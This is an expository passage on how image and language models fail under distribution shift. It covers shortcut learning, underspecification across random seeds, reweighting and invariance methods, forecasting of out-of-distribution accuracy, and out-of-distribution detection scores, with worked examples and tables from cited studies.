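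Some later networks rely less on texture but still recognise shapes far less reliably than people do. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* tested five top-performing networks on similar images, in which only the outline showed the object's shape. The networks named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. People were right in 87% of trials when asked for the shape and in 56% when asked for the texture. The networks received no such instruction, but this cannot explain the whole gap in shape recognition, because they named either the shape or the texture in only 61% of trials.

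In September 2026, Kato, He and colleagues published a much larger comparison in *iScience*. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). Some pictures were solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur without an outline. Still others filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept the object's details but removed its large outline. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, describes the design as separating overall shape, internal parts and texture.

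No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. However, a black silhouette is an unusual input for a network trained on photographs, so some of the errors may come from the unfamiliar style rather than from a tendency to ignore shape in ordinary photographs.

Networks also differ in how well they use overall shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested 86 networks on pairs of images that show different objects but are made from the same small patches, arranged differently. A network that detects only which patches are present will give both images the same label and get at most one right. With nine categories, random guessing gets both right about 1.2% of the time. Scores varied widely, and the highest went to DINOv2,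 SigLIP2 and EVA-CLIP, all trained on very large image collections without relying on ordinary class labels.

What a network learns to predict may therefore matter as much as its design. *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI* (Kar, 2026) reports a similar result for video. When objects' appearance changed but their motion stayed the same, most video recognition networks did poorly, while people remained accurate. Predictive world models, which learn to predict how a scene will develop, handled the change much better.

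### When the easy feature is partly right

An easily learned feature can limit a network even when it really does indicate the answer. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of image of the same prostate tissue. One was the colour image of stained tissue that pathologists normally examine. The other recorded how strongly the tissue absorbed infrared light in ten bands, which depends on the tissue's chemical composition.

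The researchers trained one ResNet-50 from scratch to detect tumours in images of stained tissue and another to detect them in infrared images, then tested both on new patients. Accuracy was 83.9% with the stained images but only 76.4% with the infrared ones. The infrared images contained enough information for higher accuracy, because a classifier reached 83.2% when trained on imitation stained images that another network had made from them.

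The infrared classifier had learned mostly the tissue's average chemistry. When the researchers replaced each image with its average and retrained, test accuracy on new patients fell only from 76.4% to 76.0%, compared with a drop of more than 20 points for stained tissue. Training accuracy fell from 87.6% to 82.6%, so the extra patterns that the network found in the full images improved accuracy in training but barely improved it on new patients.

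Oh and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones. In stained tissue, colour alone predicts tumours poorly, so the network has to learn texture and structure as well. In infrared images, chemistry alone is enough to classify most training examples, which leaves little loss to drive further learning, as the background did in the bird example. Tests on networks trained on a single infrared band supported this explanation. The more informative the band was, the less the networks used fine detail.

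The infrared classifier ignored structure, which made it much worse at finding tumours that filled only a small part of the image, because their signal nearly disappears in an average. Compressing the ten bands to three lowered accuracy further, to between 68.5% and 74.3%, so the number of channels was not the cause of the problem.

### Underspecification

In the bird example, 5% of the training images contradicted the shortcut. Suppose instead that the background matched the bird in every training image. A model that uses only the shape and a model that uses only the background would both score 100% in training and on any test set from the same distribution, however large. After the shift, the shape model would still score 100%, but the background model would score 50%.

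D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from cases in which a shortcut improves the test score. In one such case, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, and the doctors may have used information missing from the photograph, so a model would have to use the marks to get the best test score. Every training run would then tend to produce the same fault. In an underspecified problem, a model without the fault scores just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favours it.

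A simple model of an epidemic shows how much the predictions of two such solutions can differ. Let β be the rate at which infected people pass on a disease and D the number of days for which they remain infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both versions fit the early case numbers equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 4.5%. A forecaster cannot tell which is right from early infections alone and needs other evidence, such as how long patients stay infectious.

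### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Deep learning involves many arbitrary choices. One is the random seed, a number that determines such things as the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds and kept everything else the same. They then tested the networks on ordinary ImageNet images, on strongly corrupted ones, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings:

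| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

On pixelated images, accuracy within two standard deviations of the mean ranged from about 15% to 25%. The networks' ImageNet scores did not reliably predict which ones would do better. But most of the drop was common to all 50 networks, so the seed explains only a small part of it.

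Every network scored about 26% on ObjectNet, but on average two of them gave different answers to 51% of the images. On ImageNet images from the same classes, they disagreed on about 25%. An operator could therefore predict a new network's accuracy on ObjectNet quite well from the others, but not its answers. Pretraining on many more images reduced the disagreement but did not remove it. A larger network pretrained this way disagreed with its copies on 9% of the ImageNet images and 25% of the ObjectNet images.

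The researchers found similar differences among ten networks they trained to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in their random starting weights for the final stage of training. Their AUROC varied more on photographs from a new type of camera than on the standard test set. The smaller number of images from the new camera, 287 compared with 3,712 in the standard set, would by itself increase the variation, but the difference was still statistically significant in a test that allowed for this (p = 0.007). The relationship between confidence and accuracy was nearly identical in two of the networks on all four familiar camera types, but differed clearly between them on the new type.

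A comparison of ten networks that identify skin conditions was less conclusive. Accuracy varied between the networks by more than chance would explain for only one of four skin types (p = 0.03). One such result in four tests is weak evidence, and D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

In a language experiment with clearer results, they trained five copies of BERT, an early language model with 340 million parameters, and adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models agreed with human judgements about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90.

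To test for gender stereotypes, the researchers measured whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. They compared these ratings with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation was about 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others. In a second task, identifying whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the corresponding correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A model's accuracy on either task was only weakly related to how strongly it relied on gender.

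D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simplified network with random first-layer weights. They proved that each such network has a small shift in the inputs that greatly increases its error, up to about threefold in their examples, but hardly affects another network built the same way with different random weights. A developer who tests one network for such weaknesses may therefore learn little about the network that replaces it.

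### How underspecification differs from overfitting

Overfitting means that a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples from the same distribution. A held-out test set reveals it, and more training data usually reduces it. An underspecified training procedure can produce many models that show no such gap but behave differently from one another in deployment.

More data from the same source helps with underspecification only if it includes cases where the competing features predict different labels. A million more images of waterbirds on water would not help a network separate the bird from its background, but a few hundred images of waterbirds on land might.

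The two problems can occur together. On Waterbirds, the networks correctly classified every training image in the worst group but only 60% of the new ones, so they had overfit to that group's training images. A held-out test set can reveal this if the developer knows which groups to score separately and has enough examples of each.

### Reweighting groups

If a developer knows the shortcut, the training procedure can give more weight to examples that contradict it. Sagawa and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss:

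minimise over f: max_g R_g(f)

Here R_g(f) is the average loss of model f on group g. A model with a low loss on every group also has a low loss on any mixture of them, so in principle its loss stays low even if waterbirds on land become common.

With standard settings the method helped on Waterbirds but not on hair colour. The networks could fit every training example, which left almost no loss in any group for the method to act on. It worked much better when the researchers stopped training early, before the networks had memorised the exceptions:

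| Training method | Waterbirds, worst group | Hair colour, worst group | Sentences, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Stopping early made ordinary training much worse on both image tasks. A network that cannot fit every example lowers its average loss most by getting the common groups right, so it fails on the rare one. Average accuracy was one to four points lower for group DRO with early stopping than for ordinary training.

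The method requires a group label for every training example, so someone must already have identified the shortcut. It also assumes that only the proportions of the groups will change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested methods on a version of Waterbirds with a different mix of species in the smallest group. Most existing methods did notably worse on the new mix. One of them, PDE, had slightly outperformed the paper's method on the original images, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7%. The paper's method held up better because its training also accounts for changes within each group.

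### Invariance across environments

Another approach uses data from several environments, such as hospitals or cameras, and looks for features that predict the answer equally well in all of them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features whose relation to the answer differs between environments. Risk extrapolation (V-REx) instead penalises differences in the loss itself. It minimises

average of R_e(f) + λ × variance of R_e(f)

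where R_e(f) is the loss in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of images from one nature reserve and 85% from another. A model that uses only the background has error rates of 5% and 15%. A model that recognises shapes imperfectly has an error rate of 10% at both. Their average error is the same, so a developer who compares averages has no reason to prefer either. The variance penalty favours the shape model because its error rate is the same at both reserves. But if the background matched in 95% of images at both reserves, the background model's error rate would be 5% at both, and the penalty would not affect it. The method can therefore remove a shortcut only if the shortcut's reliability differs between the training environments.

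Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, questioned how much such methods had achieved. Earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing the final model, so their results were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing between models. Carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the best specialised methods across the datasets.

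They also argue that a method is incomplete unless it says how to choose its settings. V-REx, for example, needs a value for λ. A developer who picks the value that works best in the test environment uses information that would not be available before deployment.

This result is compatible with the large gains from group DRO, because Sagawa and colleagues knew what the shortcut was and tested on groups that were present in training, while DomainBed tests models on environments that were absent from it. The earlier comparison on data that change over time matches the DomainBed result, while the one on prostate scans showed a modest benefit.

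Oh and colleagues tried many of these remedies on their infrared images. For IRM and V-REx, they treated copies with altered colours as separate environments. "Just Train Twice" (JTT) gives more weight to examples that a first model found difficult, so it needs no group labels:

| Training on infrared images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.4% |
| V-REx | 79.1% |
| IRM | 79.2% |
| Randomly altered colours | 79.7% |
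| JTT | 80.4% |
| Combined with imitation stained images | 84.7% |

The 95% confidence intervals extend about five to seven points on either side, so the order of the middle four means little. Oh and colleagues suggest that the standard methods gained so little partly because they suppress the easy feature. Suppressing it works when the feature is the background behind a bird, but tissue chemistry is real evidence of a tumour, and a network that ignores it loses useful information. The imitation stained images kept the chemistry available and made structure easier for the network to learn from. The researchers needed pairs of stained and infrared images of the same tissue to produce these imitations.

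Developers can also choose among models with equally good test scores, since underspecification means that some of them may already behave as required. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests that check specific behaviours, such as accuracy on a new camera or the effect of swapping "man" for "woman". A developer with the 100 sentence models could use such a test to choose one that relies little on gender, with almost no loss of accuracy. Developers can only test for behaviours they have thought of, and they have to repeat the tests each time they retrain the model, because the outcome can depend on the seed.

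## How well the loss of accuracy can be forecast

Average accuracy can be much more regular than individual answers. The fifty networks, for example, scored almost the same on ObjectNet but often disagreed on single images. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a similar regularity among models that had little in common except their training distribution.

### Accuracy on the line

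Miller and colleagues compared more than 3,000 models that differed in design, settings, training time and amount of training data. They tested each model on new data from the distribution it was trained on and on data from a different one, then plotted the two accuracies against each other. For many pairs of distributions, the points lay close to a straight line, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line.

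The points fit a line best on the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The line is then

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

One example is ImageNet-V2, a test set that researchers collected by closely repeating the original ImageNet procedure. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fitted a line with slope a = 0.946 and intercept b = −0.309 to 50 networks. A network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet has a probit of 0.706. The line gives 0.946 × 0.706 − 0.309 = 0.359, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 64% on ImageNet-V2. For a network with 85% accuracy on ImageNet, the line predicts 75%, which is ten points lower but still above the first network's 64%.

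The table shows how closely the models followed such lines. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy, on the probit scale, that the line accounts for:

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | a repeat of its collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | worst region, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
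| Wildlife photographs | new cameras, pretrained networks | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | new cameras, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Miller and colleagues list all of these as precise trends, but an R² of 0.536 leaves almost half the variation unexplained. The highest values are also partly due to the wide range of models, some of which saw only 1% of the training data. A line can fit such a range very well and still be too imprecise to distinguish two good models. The researchers therefore propose the stricter conjecture that, for shifts such as ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, any model trained in the ordinary way on the original data falls within one percentage point of the fitted curve.

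More training data of the same kind, longer training and different settings moved models along the line but not off it. On several shifts, older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an input by its most similar training examples, followed the same line as deep networks.

A simple theory explains how this can happen. Suppose the inputs of two classes form round Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier whose weights θ have length 1 then has a probit accuracy of θ·μ/σ. Let the shift replace μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and σ with γσ. The new probit accuracy is

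(α/γ)(θ·μ/σ) + (β/γσ)(θ·Δ)

In d dimensions, θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. The last term is therefore close to zero, and all linear classifiers lie near a line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, an accuracy of 95% falls to 87.5%.

The argument holds only if the direction of the shift is independent of the models, so it fails if an attacker chooses the direction. It also implies a poor fit when noise changes the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. When they added independent noise to every pixel value, R² was 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

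### Effective robustness

A new training method may raise OOD accuracy only because it raises ID accuracy. To account for this, Taori and colleagues, who compared 204 ImageNet models, defined effective robustness as a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy the line predicts from its ID accuracy. A network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet and 70% on ImageNet-V2 has an effective robustness of six points, because the line predicts 64%. A network with 85% and 75% has an effective robustness of zero, even though it is more accurate on both datasets.

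Effective robustness can mislead on its own. If the network with 85% accuracy on the original test set and 75% on the shifted one started giving random answers half the time, its accuracies would fall to about 42.5% and 37.5%. The line predicts only 31% on the shifted set for a network that scores 42.5% on the original, so the network would gain about six points of effective robustness while becoming much less accurate on both sets.

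Networks pretrained on images and captions from the web made genuine gains. The best-known example is CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. It can then classify an image without training on the task, by comparing the image with a written description of each class. Researchers call this zero-shot prediction. On a repeat of the CIFAR-10 collection, Miller and colleagues found two zero-shot CLIP models slightly above the line. ImageNet networks, also used without training on CIFAR-10, were further above it. When the researchers trained ImageNet networks further on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose on both test sets, but the networks returned to the line. This suggests that part of the usual loss comes from adapting to the peculiarities of one collection.

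Later work attributed CLIP's robustness mainly to its data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that changing the source of the training images substantially changed robustness, and ruled out the number of training images, the use of language and the loss function as main causes. In *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022), damaging the captions, for example with a cipher that replaced every letter, affected accuracy but not effective robustness.

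*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) cites an experiment in which CLIP remained robust when researchers trained it without images like those in the shifted test sets. This is evidence against the objection that CLIP is robust simply because it has seen such images. According to *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), CLIP's robustness advantage is largest in zero-shot prediction, and further training on one target distribution can reduce it.

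### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Fitting the line requires testing at least a few models on labelled inputs from the new distribution. An operator with only unlabelled inputs must make an assumption about the shift.

Suppose half the patients in the training data have an infection, and 80% of infected patients and 10% of the others cough. A model that diagnoses an infection whenever a patient coughs is right 85% of the time. In the training data 45% of patients cough, but at a new clinic only 24% do. Under label shift, infections are rarer at the clinic but cause the same symptoms, so 20% of patients are infected and the model is right 88% of the time. Under covariate shift, patients who cough are as likely to be infected as before, and so are patients who don't, so the model is right 83.5% of the time. The clinic's unlabelled records would be the same in both cases, so nobody could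 tell from them whether accuracy had risen or fallen.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without restrictions on the classifier, unlabelled data determine its accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift determine P(y|x) in deployment. No method can therefore work for every kind of shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that forecasting methods commonly assume that P(y|x) is unchanged. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that theoretical bounds have the same problem because of the term λ*.

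### Thresholded confidence step by step

The simplest forecast of accuracy is the network's average confidence on the new inputs, but this is usually too high because networks tend to be overconfident on shifted data. Garg and colleagues instead count how many inputs fall below a confidence threshold, a method they call average thresholded confidence (ATC).

Suppose a classifier labels eight of ten held-out images correctly, with confidences of 99, 98, 97, 95, 93, 90, 85, 80, 70 and 55%. The forecast then takes three steps:

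1. Choose a threshold so that the share of held-out images below it equals the error rate. Here two of ten must fall below it, so 75% works.
2. Run the classifier on unlabelled images from the new distribution. Suppose the confidences are 97, 94, 90, 86, 78, 72, 66, 60, 52 and 45%.
3. Count the images below the threshold. There are five, so the forecast is 50% accuracy.

Average confidence would give a forecast of 74%. The method relies on the same threshold still giving the right count after the shift, but it does not require confidence to equal the chance of being right.

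Garg and colleagues compared the forecasts with true accuracy. These are average errors in percentage points, after a standard adjustment of confidence on the held-out data:

| Shift | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, simulated corruptions | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images, new years | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, unfamiliar subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
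| Objects, unfamiliar subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the classes stayed the same but their members changed, as when a network trained on some breeds of dog is tested on others. The method still predicted accuracy better than average confidence did, but with an error of 18 points it could miss a serious failure.

### Agreement between networks

Another approach measures how often two networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. Baek and colleagues plotted the agreement of many pairs of networks on familiar data against their agreement on new data, again on the probit scale. Where accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data followed a line, agreement did too, with almost the same slope and offset. For ImageNet-V2, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an offset of −0.274.

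The operator makes a forecast by fitting the agreement line and applying it to a network's ID accuracy. For a network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet, this gives 66%, compared with 64% from the accuracy line. A refined version also uses how often the network agrees with each of the others. Its average error was 1.1 points on one repeat of CIFAR-10, 2.1 on ImageNet-V2 and 1.3 on satellite images. The average error rose to 3.9 points on another repeat of CIFAR-10, where the slopes of the two lines differed significantly.

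Versions of a network saved during a single training run were enough to forecast accuracy on ImageNet-V2 with an average error of 3.6 points, so developers don't have to train many separate networks.

An operator can check without labels whether agreement follows a line, as the method requires. On tumour images from a new hospital, neither agreement (R² of 0.23) nor accuracy (R² of 0.26) followed a line, and the forecasts were off by an average of 5.5 points. Baek and colleagues observed matching slopes in neural networks but not in other kinds of models. Shortcuts can also make agreement differ from accuracy, because networks that share a shortcut can agree on the same wrong answer. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), both formed moon-like curves when the data contained a shortcut, and agreement lay above accuracy.

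### What ODP-Bench found

Earlier tests of these methods mostly used simulated corruptions. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by forecast accuracy and by true accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. They counted a method as effective if its correlation was above 0.7.

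The table includes three of the best methods. The one based on optimal transport measures how far the predicted labels on the new data are from the true labels on held-out data:

| New data | Agreement | Thresholded confidence | Optimal transport | Effective methods, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 5 |
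| Satellite images | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 4 |
| Wildlife, new cameras | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Tumours, new hospital | −0.64 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Blond men | 0.16 | 0.39 | −0.83 | 0 |
| X-rays of ill women | −0.53 | 0.05 | −0.85 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods handle simulated corruptions well but generally fail on natural shifts. The best methods they tested did better than this suggests, with agreement effective on 20 of the 29 datasets and thresholded confidence on 19, including many natural shifts.

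The methods fail most clearly when networks rely on shortcuts. Networks that associate blond hair with women often label blond men "not blond" with high confidence, so confidence does not reveal the errors. When the researchers tested single classes of a dataset without a strong shortcut, five of the methods had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79, which suggests that small group size did not cause the failures. The blond-hair test was particularly difficult for the optimal transport method, which assumes that the mix of classes changes little, because everyone in that test set belongs to the same class.

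A rank correlation measures whether a method can pick the best model, but not how well it forecasts the loss of accuracy, so a method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points could still score 1. On the tumour images, agreement ranked the models in almost reverse order, even though Baek and colleagues had found that it gave smaller errors there than competing methods.

Newer methods reduce the errors but still need assumptions. *ALSA* (2025) reports average errors below ten points on every dataset it tested, while each earlier method exceeded ten on at least one. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that evidence from the model under test alone becomes unreliable under shift, and adds guidance from a separate, broadly trained model. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*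 (2026) uses a form of optimal transport, and most of its estimated error rates were within ten points of the true ones, which is a wide margin for a detector that should make few errors.

### When better ID accuracy means worse OOD accuracy

The tumour images are the best-known case in which the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data fails. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, so random seeds cannot fully explain it. Altering the training images strongly reduced but did not eliminate it.

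The line can also slope downwards. In the bird example, the accuracy of the model that used only the background fell from 95% to 50%. A model that recognised shape with 90% accuracy in both settings would have lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy, so the model with the best ID test score would be the worse choice for OOD inputs.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can also make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. A plausible reason is that a model can fit a wrong label only by using details unrelated to the right answer, and those details may change in deployment.

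Data that seem to follow the line may hide such failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each one got right. They then searched for large subsets on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse, and checked the result on models not used in the search. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000.

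One model can be more accurate than another overall but less accurate on a group that includes most of the patients. Suppose model A scores 70% on 77% of the patients and 80% on the rest, while model B scores 72% and 50% on the same groups. Model A's overall accuracy is about 72%, compared with about 67% for model B.

Salaudeen and colleagues found that random subsets kept the positive correlation and that the most frequently misclassified examples showed almost none, so general difficulty does not explain the reversed correlation in the selected subsets. Those selected subsets were also partly recognisable. For example, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the lung lining. The size of a subset can still exaggerate the problem, because the correlation is based on average accuracy, and a minority of examples with a strong reverse trend could reverse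 it even if the rest had little effect. Some of that minority could be mislabelled images, on which a better model would appear to be wrong more often.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* concludes that a benchmark showing accuracy on the line cannot test whether models rely on shortcuts, because its shift does not make those shortcuts harmful. Most of the leading benchmarks it audited showed this pattern. The pattern may therefore be common in research partly because of which datasets researchers chose, and its frequency there is weak evidence of how often an operator will encounter it.

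A forecast of accuracy also doesn't apply to other measures. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compared versions of a model saved at different points in training. On familiar data, perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, fell as performance rose, with a correlation of −0.94. On OOD data, the version with the highest accuracy had one of the worst perplexities. A model can become more accurate on OOD data and still have a higher loss, because it is more confident when it is wrong.

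### From a population to a single input

A forecast of 64% means that a network should classify about 640 of 1,000 random images from the new distribution correctly, give or take about 30 from chance alone. If nothing else is known about an image, 64% is also the best estimate of the chance that the network will classify it correctly. That estimate may no longer apply once something else is known. The pedestrian detector was right on 81% of all images in the extended service, but only 60% of those taken at night.

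The forecast does not identify which answers are wrong, even when the method examines each input. Suppose a network misclassifies 30 of 100 images. Thresholded confidence places 30 images below its threshold and so forecasts 70% accuracy, but only 15 of those 30 are misclassified. The forecast is still correct because the 15 errors above the threshold cancel out the 15 correct answers below it. An operator who discarded every image below the threshold would lose 15 correct answers and still have 15 errors among the remaining 70.

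## Whether a model can recognise unfamiliar inputs

An OOD detector flags individual inputs that look unfamiliar, whereas an accuracy forecast describes a whole population. The system can then decline to answer, slow down or ask a person. Detectors often work well on inputs that differ strongly from the training data, but much less well on inputs that resemble it. Even a good detector's alarms are mostly false when OOD inputs are rare.

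### Scores and thresholds

A typical detector computes a score s(x) for each input, accepts the input if the score reaches a threshold, and flags it otherwise. Developers can set the threshold without any OOD examples. For example, they can score 1,000 held-out ID inputs and place the threshold just above the 50 lowest scores. The detector then flags about 5% of future ID inputs. The share of OOD inputs it flags depends on their scores, which nobody knows in advance.

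The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), another name for the softmax confidence. If p_j is the softmax probability of class j, the score is

s(x) = max_j p_j

The maximum softmax probability measures how strongly a model favours one known class over the others. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a baseline because both misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs tend to receive lower confidence than correctly classified ones.

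The energy score uses the logits a₁, …, a_K directly and measures their overall size:

s(x) = ln(exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_K))

Logits of 2 and 0 give an energy score of 2.1, and logits of 12 and 10 give 12.1, although the MSP is 88% in both cases. The score is useful only if familiar inputs produce larger logits than unfamiliar ones. *CURE-OOD* (2026) describes a model that predicts patients' survival and produces strongly negative logits for familiar scans but less negative ones for unfamiliar scans, so an energy detector flags the familiar scans instead.

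The Mahalanobis score uses the features h(x) in the network's last hidden layer. The developer calculates the average features μ_c of each training class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary around those averages. The score is

s(x) = −min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis score is the negative squared distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, measured relative to the features' normal variation. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 1 adds 1 to the squared distance when the feature's standard deviation is 1, but 100 when it is 0.1.

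The Mahalanobis score can detect differences in the features that the other two scores miss. The last layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix to produce the logits, and some changes in the features leave the logits unchanged. *CORE* (2026) calls this a blind spot of every score based on logits. Its tests also show a weakness of feature-based scores, whose performance differed more between convolutional networks and Transformers than the performance of any other type of score.

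### Calibration under shift

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Even poorly calibrated confidence can help detect unfamiliar inputs if it is usually lower for them than for familiar ones. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. The AUROC for separating digits from noise was still 0.90, because most real digits received even higher confidence.

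Calibration matters when an operator uses the model's confidence score itself, for example by sending every case below 90% to a doctor. Covariate shift can make calibration worse, as Ovadia and colleagues found in a 2019 experiment on corrupted images. Label shift can too, even when the inputs look ordinary. A network calibrated on summer patients underestimates the risk of infection in winter, when infections are more common.

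Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, looked for a way to detect wrong answers when confidence is misleading. They altered each image in six mild ways, such as rotating or blurring it slightly, and recorded how often the predicted label stayed the same and how much the confidence changed. On clean images, this consistency score detected wrong answers less well than MSP in every family of models. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, it did better than the gap between the two largest logits, and its advantage grew with the network's overconfidence. But this advantage did not extend to new kinds of shift, so the score is not a general replacement for confidence.

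Networks that classify scans of the retina also gave many wrong answers that stayed the same under all six alterations. Label shift between the training and test scans caused part of the problem. Correcting for the new class frequencies removed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency.

### Uncertain answers and unusual features

Li and colleagues argue that these scores measure the wrong things. MSP and energy measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose, and the Mahalanobis score measures whether the features are unusual. None of the three directly measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

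They illustrate the problem with a ResNet-18, a small residual network, trained to recognise only airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified about 95% of new images of these classes correctly. They then tested it on images of dogs. A network can tell a cat from an airplane or a truck by traits that dogs share, so training did not require it to learn what separates cats from dogs. The network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

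Confidence can fail in the same way. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks was about as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks. Networks can also be unsure about in-distribution images, because many ImageNet photographs show several objects and leave a network unsure which label to give. Scores based on logits separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

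To find out how much information the features contained, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both ID and OOD features, which a real detector does not have. They treated the oracle's error, 1 minus its AUROC, as the minimum for any detector that uses those features. On ImageNet-OOD, which contains images from new classes, this error was above 5% even for the largest DINOv2 model, which learned from internet-scale data. The figure is not a strict minimum, since a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

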